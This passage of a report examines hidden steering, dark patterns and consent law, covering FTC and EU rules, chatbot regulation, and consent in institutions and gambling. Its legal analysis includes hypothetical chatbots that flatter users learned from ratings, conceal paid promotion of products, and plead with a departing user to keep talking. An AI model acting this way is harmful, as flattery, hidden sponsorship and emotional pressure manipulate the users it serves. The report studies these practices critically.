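| Live warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the group with the dismissible warning did clearly better than the group without help. In that group, 13 percent chose the worse hotel, compared with half of those without help. The difference between the two kinds of live warning could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that forcing people to write an answer is counterproductive. The briefings may also have helped a little.

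Participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80 percent never flagged any of the manipulative messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. They may be right, but someone the dog has just warned has little reason to click a flag as well. A comparison between patterns supports their point better. Participants flagged false claims to human experience most often, at 14 percent, yet the manipulation still succeeded 73 percent of the time.

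The dog also barked at about four messages per person that were not supposed to contain a dark pattern. The compliance figures cover only the steered decisions, so they don't measure whether false alarms also put people off good suggestions. The session lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and after a month of warnings many users might dismiss them without reading. But the test suggests that a specific warning at the moment of decision can protect people in a way that general disclosures have not.

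### Harmless influence or failed protection

When a default still influences people's choices after it is disclosed, its defenders can argue that people understood it and didn't mind, while critics can reply that the disclosure failed to protect them. The choices are consistent with both explanations, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

People cannot have accepted a disclosure they did not take in. Michaelsen notes that in several experiments only about half the participants, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60 percent did when a message pointed it out. The disclosure did nothing for the rest. In a different experiment, however, 71 percent of the students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. They would have learned little from a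 disclosure, so its lack of effect on such people does not mean it failed.

What people would choose without the default also matters. In the advance directive study, some people learned about the ticks only after completing the first form. The ticks were fully explained to them, and they then filled in a blank second form. Of their answers on it, 47.3 percent favoured comfort if the ticks on the first form had done so, and 36.3 percent if they had not. The first forms were assigned at random, so roughly 11 answers in every 100 depended on which one people had received. Defenders can say that these people had no firm view about dialysis and that either answer suited them. The overall goal of care didn't change, which supports this. Loewenstein and colleagues also mention less flattering explanations, such as mental laziness or a wish to be consistent.

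The best evidence for the critics comes from an exercise that Steffel and colleagues added to their disclosure. Before choosing features for the imaginary flat, some people wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each. With the disclosure alone, people took 4.4 more upgrades when the upgrades were the default than when the standard versions were. Adding the exercise reduced the difference to 2.4. If people had already considered the default and accepted it, writing down their reasons should have changed little. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no effect, so the extra time does not explain the result.

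To separate the two readings properly, a study would ask people what they want before they see any default, since the default may change what they want. It would then give them a default with a disclosure, check that they understood it, and offer them a free chance to switch a few weeks later. If those who understood kept the default and it matched their earlier wishes, it would be fair to call the default harmless. If many switched, the disclosure would not have protected them.

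Until someone runs such a study, the harmless reading is most convincing for small matters that people have no strong views about, such as whipped cream. It is much less convincing when the operator gains at the customer's expense, because the landlord who admitted wanting a tax break benefited from his default as much as the one who cared about the environment.

The more promising alternatives change the situation in which people choose. Writing down reasons halved the effect of a default, though hardly anyone would do it for every purchase. Live warnings take less effort from the user, and letting people decide in private, with time to reconsider, reduces the pressure to please an adviser. The largest improvement came from removing the reason to steer. In the coin experiment, advisers exaggerated least when they earned more for accurate guesses. In the book experiment, leaving out the instruction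 to sell made far more difference than adding a label.

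## Consumer law: when hidden steering is unlawful

A company has less reason to steer its customers when a court or regulator can penalise it for doing so. But neither American nor European law forbids hidden steering as such. If it did, a supermarket would break the law by keeping the milk at the back. A regulator must also prove something else, such as a false impression, a substantial injury or a decision that the customer wouldn't otherwise have made.

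### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can win a case by proving either deception or unfairness.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983:

- A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
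- The people it is likely to mislead are behaving reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a group such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It judges the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in small print may not correct a misleading headline. But a cruise line that puts a bar on the way to dinner hasn't given its passengers a false impression, even if it sells more drinks as a result.

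Unfairness doesn't require a false impression. Congress wrote the test into the act in 1994:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Under a 1980 FTC statement, a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. Whether people noticed the steering matters mainly to the second element, which is whether they could reasonably have avoided the harm. A customer can't avoid a charge she doesn't know about, but she could have ignored a button she saw and understood.

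The best-known American case on dark patterns concerned Amazon's subscription service, Prime. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon's confusing screens led people to enrol without knowing it, and that the company deliberately made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, the cancellation process, which Amazon named "Iliad" after Homer's long poem, had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" in documents that became public before the trial.

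The FTC relied on section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. These duties are easier to enforce than the ban on unfairness because they don't require weighing an injury against benefits. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details too early. He also rejected its argument that the law was too vague, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) recounts.

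Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, in the first week of a jury trial expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for customers. It must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling about as easy as joining (Willkie, 2025). Amazon insisted that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025). Because the case ended early, no jury decided whether the screens were unfair under section 5.

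The settlement is also an imperfect guide to chatbots. Amazon's alleged tricks led to card charges, which made the injury easy to count, and its own staff had written about them. A chatbot that learned to flatter people from their thumbs-up ratings may not cause any such charge, and its developer may have no incriminating emails about the flattery.

### The European tests

The European Union's main law on steering is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers any trader who targets consumers in the EU, before, during and after a purchase, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, explains. An annex lists practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. An authority that wants to act against anything else has to show that the practice is unfair in one of these ways:

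- **It is misleading.** The trader gives false information, presents true information deceptively, or hides something important, such as the commercial purpose of a message.
- **It is aggressive.** The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and this significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice.
- **It breaches the general clause.** The practice falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts people's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

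Misleading and aggressive practices must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" that he wouldn't otherwise have made. The authority therefore needs evidence that a decision would probably change but doesn't have to prove injury. This makes the directive better suited to cases of steering than the American test for unfairness.

EU consumer law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, a standard that seems to offer little protection to people who never open the settings page. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions. Experiments on defaults should therefore be usable as evidence, though the court did not say how large an effect has to be.

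Article 25 of the Digital Services Act appears to be a more direct ban. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies even if the user has bought nothing and suffered no injury. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity.

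Article 25 applies to very little of what chatbots do, though. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition, although a companion app that publishes characters made by its users might count as a platform for that part of its service. The article also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a gap that lawmakers left deliberately.

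The AI Act applies to chatbots whether or not they are platforms. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans an AI system when all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
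- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most everyday steering, such as leading someone to buy the wrong headphones, does not cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The act's preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Lawyers can also argue about whether "purposefully" covers a technique that a model learned in training without anyone asking for it. Goodwin (2025) concludes that the act places minimal obligations on chatbots in general.

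### European rules in force and on the way

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes a narrow exception where this is obvious. Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed many of the act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but did not delay this duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

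The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) presents its July guidelines on these duties as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. The guidelines will apply only after they are formally adopted in all the EU's languages, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). But a company can fully comply with Article 50 without revealing that it earns a commission on the tent its chatbot recommends.

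The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go much further. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that binds companies directly, and let the Commission itself fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reviewed it the next day, neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force.

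Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would close the gap in the Digital Services Act by covering every trader, not only platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that ten dark patterns would be unlawful in all circumstances, among them false claims of low stock, pre-ticked boxes for extras, and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

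Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which matters for chatbots that keep people talking. They also welcome its recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, and not only because of age or disability. However, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgement. A widower who talks to a companion app in the week after a funeral might qualify, but a man who is just bored and lonely probably wouldn't.

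### American rules on companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study creates no new duties and can take years. The FTC began a comparable study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024.

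States have moved faster. The table gives the main duties of four state laws as enacted.

| State and start date | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 (mental health chatbots only) | Tell users that the chatbot is an AI. Label any advertising in the conversation and name the sponsor. Don't use what people write to target ads. | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, September 2025 | Tell customers that a chatbot isn't human if they might reasonably think it is. | The state's law on unfair trade practices |
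| New York, November 2025 | Tell all users of AI companions that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours. | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, January 2026 | Tell users if they might reasonably mistake a companion for a human. Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

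California and New York also require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York's notice has to say only that the user isn't talking to a human, though news reports sometimes describe both states' notices as break reminders. In the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, so the three-hour repeat notice would reach only exceptionally heavy users, who may need it most.

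Washington's House Bill 2225, a 2026 law that takes effect in January 2027, bars companion chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation.

The federal government may yet limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In the same order, he asked for a proposal to Congress that would override many of these laws but leave child-safety rules alone. That exemption would protect the reminders for minors better than New York's, which also cover adults.

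### Consent on a cruise ticket

A company accused of steering often replies that the customer agreed to its terms. American courts accept quite weak forms of agreement, and a leading precedent involves a cruise. Eulala and Russel Shute, from Washington State, booked and paid for a Carnival cruise through a travel agent. Carnival then sent them tickets printed with a clause requiring passengers to bring any lawsuit in Florida. Mrs Shute slipped on a mat during a tour of the ship's galley off the coast of Mexico, and the couple sued in Washington.

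In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced the clause by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that passengers don't negotiate such terms but thought this one reasonable, because a cruise line carries people from many places and could otherwise be sued in all of them, and because naming a court in advance avoids disputes about where to sue. It also reasoned that passengers benefit through lower fares, but cited no figures. It said courts must still check such clauses for basic fairness, and it found no sign of bad faith or fraud.

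The court didn't decide whether the Shutes had received fair notice, because they had essentially conceded that they had. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens attached a copy of the ticket to show how small the print was. He also observed that many passengers would see the clause only after paying, when the ticket's terms denied them a refund.

Chatbot terms of service rest on much the same reasoning. In 1996, a federal appeals court cited *Shute* in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* when it enforced a licence that a customer found inside a box of software. For websites and apps, courts now generally ask whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user clearly signalled agreement, for example by pressing a button next to a link to them. Users can therefore be bound by terms they haven't read, including a requirement to resolve disputes by private arbitration,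 which OpenAI has long imposed on most American consumers.

Chatbot users have in one respect consented more fully than the Shutes did, because they can see the terms before they sign up and a new user loses nothing by declining. A user who receives new terms after two years of daily use is more like a passenger who already holds a ticket. He can still refuse, but he may lose an assistant that has information about his work and family.

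*Shute*, though, concerned only where a passenger could sue, not whether the company had misled her. A customer's agreement doesn't bind the FTC, which can treat the small print itself as part of a deception. In 2009 it took action against the retailer Sears, which had paid people ten dollars to install "research" software. The software recorded nearly everything they did online, including in secure sessions with banks and pharmacies, and Sears explained this only deep in a long licence agreement. The customers had formally agreed, but the FTC alleged that the overall impression had misled them.

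European law is less willing to enforce such terms. Under a 1993 directive, a term that nobody negotiated doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. In a 2000 case about encyclopaedias sold on instalments in Spain, the Court of Justice held that a clause sending disputes to the seller's home court was unfair. The Shutes would probably have won under that rule.

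### Chats used for training unless the user objects

Suppose a man accepts a chatbot company's new terms without seeing the switch that lets it train on his chats. The switch is already on, so the company trains its next model on his conversations about his divorce.

The FTC would struggle to prove substantial injury. The man has lost no money, nobody may ever read the chats, and any discomfort he feels is emotional harm, which ordinarily doesn't count. He could also have avoided the result by moving the switch. Deception is the better argument because it requires no injury. The FTC would say that the screen made training look like part of the terms, or hid it altogether, as Sears had hidden its tracking. The company would reply that the switch was in plain view and the wording was true. Testing what people believed they had agreed to would provide better evidence than counting how many moved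 the switch.

A company that applied its new terms to old chats would be in a weaker legal position. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the seller of a reading programme, for changing its privacy policy and applying the change to data it had collected under a stricter promise.

In Europe, data protection law matters more than consumer law in this case. If a company relies on consent, a switch that is already on isn't enough, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. But a company can argue that it has a legitimate interest in training its AI and that users can object. A German appeals court accepted this in May 2025 for Meta's use of public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Private chats are more sensitive, but the hard part for a regulator would still be showing that users' interests outweigh the company's. The AI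 Act's ban on manipulation hardly applies, because the sign-up screen, not the AI system, steered the man.

### A chatbot that talks up sponsored goods

In this case a shopping assistant praises a tent whose maker has paid for promotion, says little about a better one, and doesn't mention the payment. This is the easiest of the three cases for a regulator. The FTC has long treated an advertisement as deceptive if it looks like independent advice, and set out this position in a 2015 statement on ads that resemble articles. The payment is plainly material, since most shoppers would want to know about it.

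The regulator would do better to challenge the hidden payment than the praise. American law tolerates puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable person takes as a factual claim. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbots mostly used superlatives and rarely stated plain falsehoods.

A case is even easier to prove under the European directive. Its annex bans paid promotion in editorial content, and paid placement in search results, unless the trader makes the payment clear. If a court accepts that a chatbot's answer is editorial content or a search result, the authority doesn't have to prove that the promotion changed anyone's choice. It is unsettled whether a conversation counts as either, because lawmakers wrote these bans for other media.

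The regulator's case is much harder to prove if the word "Sponsored" appears beside the tent. The regulator must then prove that the conversation as a whole still misleads people or, in Europe, that it still distorts their decisions. The book experiment's results on labels would help the regulator, but the company could argue that its customers read the label and liked the tent anyway.

Slanted questions are harder to challenge legally than slanted praise. If the assistant asks only about comfort, it makes no false claim and may never show an ad. A regulator would need the company's instructions to the model to establish what happened. The FTC can demand these documents, but a customer can't easily find out that they exist.

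The proposed Digital Fairness Act has separate rules for software that buys on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that they are meant to stop such agents from becoming "double agents". On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain kinds, or none, with no option set by default. The rules apply to systems that can act with legal effect, so they would apparently not cover an assistant that recommends a tent but leaves the customer to buy it.

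### A companion that pleads with a departing user

A woman tells her companion app that she is going to bed. The character replies that it exists only for her and begs her to stay. She talks for another minute, then leaves.

Proving substantial injury is again the FTC's main obstacle. One lost minute is trivial, the guilt is emotional, and she could have closed the app. The agency could add up the minutes lost by millions of users, as its 1980 statement allows, but its case would be stronger with evidence that users lost sleep or that guilt kept them subscribed, which De Freitas and his colleagues did not measure.

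The character's claim to have feelings might also count as deception, but the FTC would have to explain how it could mislead adults who know they are talking to software. The argument is stronger if the company aims the app at children, because the standard is then what a reasonable child would believe.

The European ban on aggressive practices looks like a better fit. Two entries in the directive's annex resemble the companion's tactics. One bars traders from giving consumers the impression that they can't leave the premises until they sign a contract, and the other bars traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy. But these entries concern shops and sales, and the woman wasn't on anyone's premises or buying anything.

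An authority would therefore have to prove undue influence, which means using a position of power to put pressure on someone in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. It can argue that staying in the chat is a transactional decision, as the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive suggests. But it would have difficulty showing that a sentence on a screen significantly limited that ability in someone who left a minute later. The AI Act's test is even harder to meet, because that extra minute would have to involve significant harm.

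Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make much of this proof unnecessary by requiring companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. These include "certain AI interactions", according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, mentions AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong use. The pleading would stay on for anyone who didn't find the switch, unless it also broke the general ban on manipulation.

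The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would also cover general chatbots.

### The case against wider rules

Critics of the Digital Fairness Act argue that Europe already has the laws it needs. Peters (2026) makes this argument for a trade association of technology companies in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, and adds that the proposal contradicts the Commission's promise to cut red tape. Even Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group and wants stricter rules, agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but she says companies still use it because regulators have to prove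 unfairness case by case. The Amazon case supports both arguments. The FTC obtained $2.5 billion under laws it already had, but only after two years of litigation and with help from a statute about one specific kind of sale.

A more serious objection is that the new terms are vague. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category with no clinical evidence, and argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might also describe a good novel. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but consumer law has never required a medical diagnosis, and a fake countdown deceives people whether or not they become addicted.

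Rules about relationships are especially hard to apply. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for a harm that emerges only over time. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every teenager who mentions feeling lonely, including those a friendly reply would have helped. In the United States, companies can also argue that a law about what a chatbot may say restricts free speech. In 2025, early in a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

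Wider rules can also annoy the people they are meant to protect. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that 58 percent of consultation respondents wanted people to opt in to such features, but that figure covers only respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. She also warns that off switches could end up like cookie banners, which companies made so tedious that people blamed the law, though this is an argument against weak rules as much as wide ones.

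The expected benefits are uncertain too. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on whether time spent with a chatbot was lost or enjoyed, and users may not be sure which it was.

These objections are weakest against narrow bans. For example, the proposal would forbid free trials that turn into paid plans without the customer's acceptance. A company can tell before launch whether its trial does this, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon, but neither could do the same for "emotional dependencies".

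## Consent in hospitals, care homes, prisons and gambling venues

Consumer law mostly assumes that customers could have refused. A patient on a locked ward may be unable to refuse, because the people who ask for his agreement also decide when he goes home. Informed consent is agreement given freely by a capable person who knows what matters to the decision and can withdraw. Courts and regulators have found that a signature is weak evidence of informed consent in institutions that hold people.

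### A signature that was not enough

In 1972 two doctors in Detroit, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned to test whether destroying part of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, would control aggression. They meant to compare surgery with a hormone drug in 24 patients whom Michigan held as "criminal sexual psychopaths", but found only one suitable candidate for surgery. Court papers called him John Doe. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, and a court had committed him in 1955 without a criminal trial. He had spent more than 17 years in a state hospital.

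The doctors' procedure looked careful. Doe signed a form that listed infection, paralysis, difficulty with speech and thinking, and possible death. His parents signed too, although they later testified that they had agreed only to exploratory electrodes. One committee approved the science, and another, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent. Then a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, alerted the Detroit Free Press and sued, and the state stopped the funding. The judges ruled on the question anyway, because someone could have restarted the project.

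In Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three judges held that a patient whom the state detains against his will cannot validly consent to experimental brain surgery. Consent had to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and the judges found problems with all three:

- Doe was intelligent enough to follow an explanation, but hospital staff had made nearly every decision for him for 17 years. He testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted.
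- Nobody understood the operation's risks and benefits well enough to explain them to him.
- His release might depend on cooperating. Staff also decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative.

The judges called this atmosphere "inherently coercive" even if nobody directly pressured the patient. They also ruled that a guardian could not give the consent that the patient was unable to give.

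According to a footnote, Doe told a member of the consent committee in January 1973, while he was in the clinic waiting for the electrodes, that he would seek the surgery even if he were not confined. After the court released him, he withdrew his consent. He was only one man, and the lawsuit had revealed much about the risks by then. But this is still the most telling evidence, because people rarely get to answer the same question both inside an institution and outside it.

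The defendants pointed out that 13 other patients at Doe's old hospital had written a letter refusing the surgery. The judges dismissed the letter as irrelevant. That seems too quick, because the letter shows that patients could refuse, although it doesn't show that a patient who agreed had chosen freely.

The ruling was narrow. The judges held that confinement made the patient's consent too unreliable for an operation that was dangerous, irreversible and of doubtful benefit. They said he could still consent to accepted brain surgery, and perhaps to this operation once it was no longer experimental. A county court's decision binds few other judges, but a California appeal court later called this one "instructive and persuasive" in *Aden v. Younger*.

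### Research with prisoners

The US Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974. Its Belmont Report of 1979, reproduced in full in the US health department's *Read the Belmont Report*, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people what they need to know, make sure they have understood it, with a test if necessary, and avoid coercion and undue influence. Coercion is a deliberate threat, while undue influence is an excessive or improper offer. An offer that would be fine for most people can be improper for someone especially vulnerable.

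Prisoners presented the commission with a dilemma. Respect for them seemed to require letting them volunteer like anyone else, but prison conditions might lead them to volunteer for things they would refuse outside. Federal rules allow some research under extra conditions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional duties of the Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, a review board must make seven findings before it approves a study, including these:

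- The advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.
- Volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks.
- Prison authorities and other prisoners cannot arbitrarily interfere with who takes part.
- Parole boards will ignore participation, and prisoners know this in advance.

A 50-dollar payment for taking part in a study would equal less than four hours' work for someone who earns 15 dollars an hour outside prison, but 200 hours' work for a prisoner who earns 25 cents an hour. The payment might therefore lead the prisoner to accept a risk he would otherwise refuse. The parole condition deals with the pressure on Doe, who thought that agreeing would help him get out.

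HHS's *Subpart C* also requires that most of the board's members have no other connection with the prison and that at least one be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. Research that HHS conducts or supports must fall into one of the categories in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permitted research involving prisoners*, such as low-risk studies of the effects of imprisonment. An expert panel of the Institute of Medicine found these categories too rigid and proposed judging each study by its risks and benefits, according to Relias Media's *IOM panel recommends changes to review of prisoner research*. The criticism is fair, because a study's category doesn't show how dangerous it is, and banning studies outside the categories can exclude prisoners from research that would help them.

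### Rights in a nursing home

Many nursing-home residents are legally free to leave but could not manage alone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* applies to homes in the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. It gives residents the right to choose when they get up and go to bed, to receive visitors, and to refuse treatment or refuse to take part in experimental research. These rights loosen the imposed timetable that Goffman saw in total institutions.

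A care home may charge for extras only if the resident specifically asks for them, and must tell her the price orally and in writing. It therefore can't bill her for something because she didn't decline it, as a cruise line does with the daily gratuity. The rules also protect her from exploitation, which they define as taking advantage of a resident for personal gain through manipulation, intimidation, threats or coercion. This definition covers manipulation even if it involves no false claim or substantial injury.

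If a court finds a resident incapable of deciding, a representative decides for her but must consider her wishes. The home must report a representative who seems to be acting against her interests. It must also give the state's ombudsman, an official who takes up residents' complaints, immediate access to her, so she has an advocate who doesn't work for the home.

Staff may not restrain a resident for discipline or convenience. If a medical symptom calls for a restraint, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation* requires staff to use the least restrictive kind for the least time and to keep re-evaluating the need for it. A sheet that staff tuck in too tightly can count as a restraint, and so can a beanbag chair that a frail woman can't get out of, even if nobody meant to confine her. If no medical symptom calls for such a restraint, permission from her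 or her daughter doesn't make it lawful, just as consent was not enough in *Kaimowitz*.

### What gambling safeguards achieve

Gamblers are free to leave, but some find it hard to do so. Gambling law therefore lets them restrict themselves in advance, mainly through self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks one venue or all venues to turn them away.

Germany has a national register of excluded gamblers that covers almost all licensed gambling. Companies must check it before each session, and they must also exclude, on their own initiative, any customer they have reason to think is at risk of addiction or betting beyond their means. Meyer (2025), in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*, analysed 303,876 exclusion requests for 2024. Gamblers made 96.8 percent of the requests themselves, and relatives and companies made the other 3.2 percent. The share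 from relatives and companies was 11.1 percent in casinos, nearly half of which are state-operated, and 0.7 percent in privately owned slot-machine halls.

Meyer suspects a conflict of interest. Earlier research estimated that people with gambling problems account for about 60 percent of German casinos' turnover. In checks on gambling halls, staff approached only 7 percent of players who showed warning signs, and 28 percent of halls let excluded players gamble. The register doesn't record why a company failed to act, but inspectors evidently need to enforce a duty that can require companies to turn away some of their highest-spending customers.

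Customers who ask for help don't always get it either. Gunnigle, Morelli and colleagues (2025), in *Are Casinos Responsive To Customers Accessing Information about Self-Exclusion?*, had researchers pose as customers and phone six casinos near Memphis, Tennessee, twice each. Basic information was available on 7 of the 12 calls, and only two casinos provided it both times. One employee asked the caller what self-exclusion was. The sample is tiny, but the law required nearly all of these casinos to train their staff on self-exclusion.

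Self-exclusion seems to help many of the people who use it. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies, several of which found that people gambled less or had fewer symptoms after excluding themselves. People who exclude themselves have usually already decided to cut down, so some would have improved anyway. But a study of casino gamblers eight years after exclusion found similar reductions among those excluded by someone else, which suggests the ban itself may help.

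Bans also fail to stop some people from gambling. In one programme that Riley and colleagues reviewed, about a third of participants gambled at a venue that was supposed to refuse them. Håkansson and Komzia (2023) report in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* that Swedish gamblers who break a national exclusion typically use online services outside the scheme. In interviews for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, people who had used the Swedish scheme described major benefits but wanted clearer obstacles to returning to gambling when an exclusion ended.

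Spending limits are a milder restriction. A player might decide on Monday to deposit no more than 50 euros that week. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* explains that he can usually lower the limit at once but has to wait before raising it. The wait stops him from reversing Monday's decision during a losing streak on Friday.

Few gamblers set a limit voluntarily. Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31 percent did. In an Australian experiment, messages suggesting a limit raised the share of customers who set one from 0.08 to 0.71 percent. One remedy is to require every online player to set a limit but let them choose the amount, an arrangement that *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes as typical.

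Researchers disagree about whether gambling limits help the people who most need them. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, a review of reviews, calls the evidence inconclusive and repeats a warning that problem gamblers tend to set higher limits and then exceed them. *'Playing to extinction'* disputes the idea that limits backfire, having found that the references behind an earlier claim did not support it. The review of reviews also reports an argument for universal, binding limits, which has some force because results from limits that people can ignore reveal little about binding ones.

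Personal contact can help too. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* reports that a Swedish company phoned customers whose play suggested they were at risk. Afterwards, 11 percent of them excluded themselves, compared with 8 percent of a control group, and 10 percent set a limit, compared with 5 percent of the control group. The gains were modest, and a private company might be less willing to make the calls.

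### Experiments on users who don't know

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread between users. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

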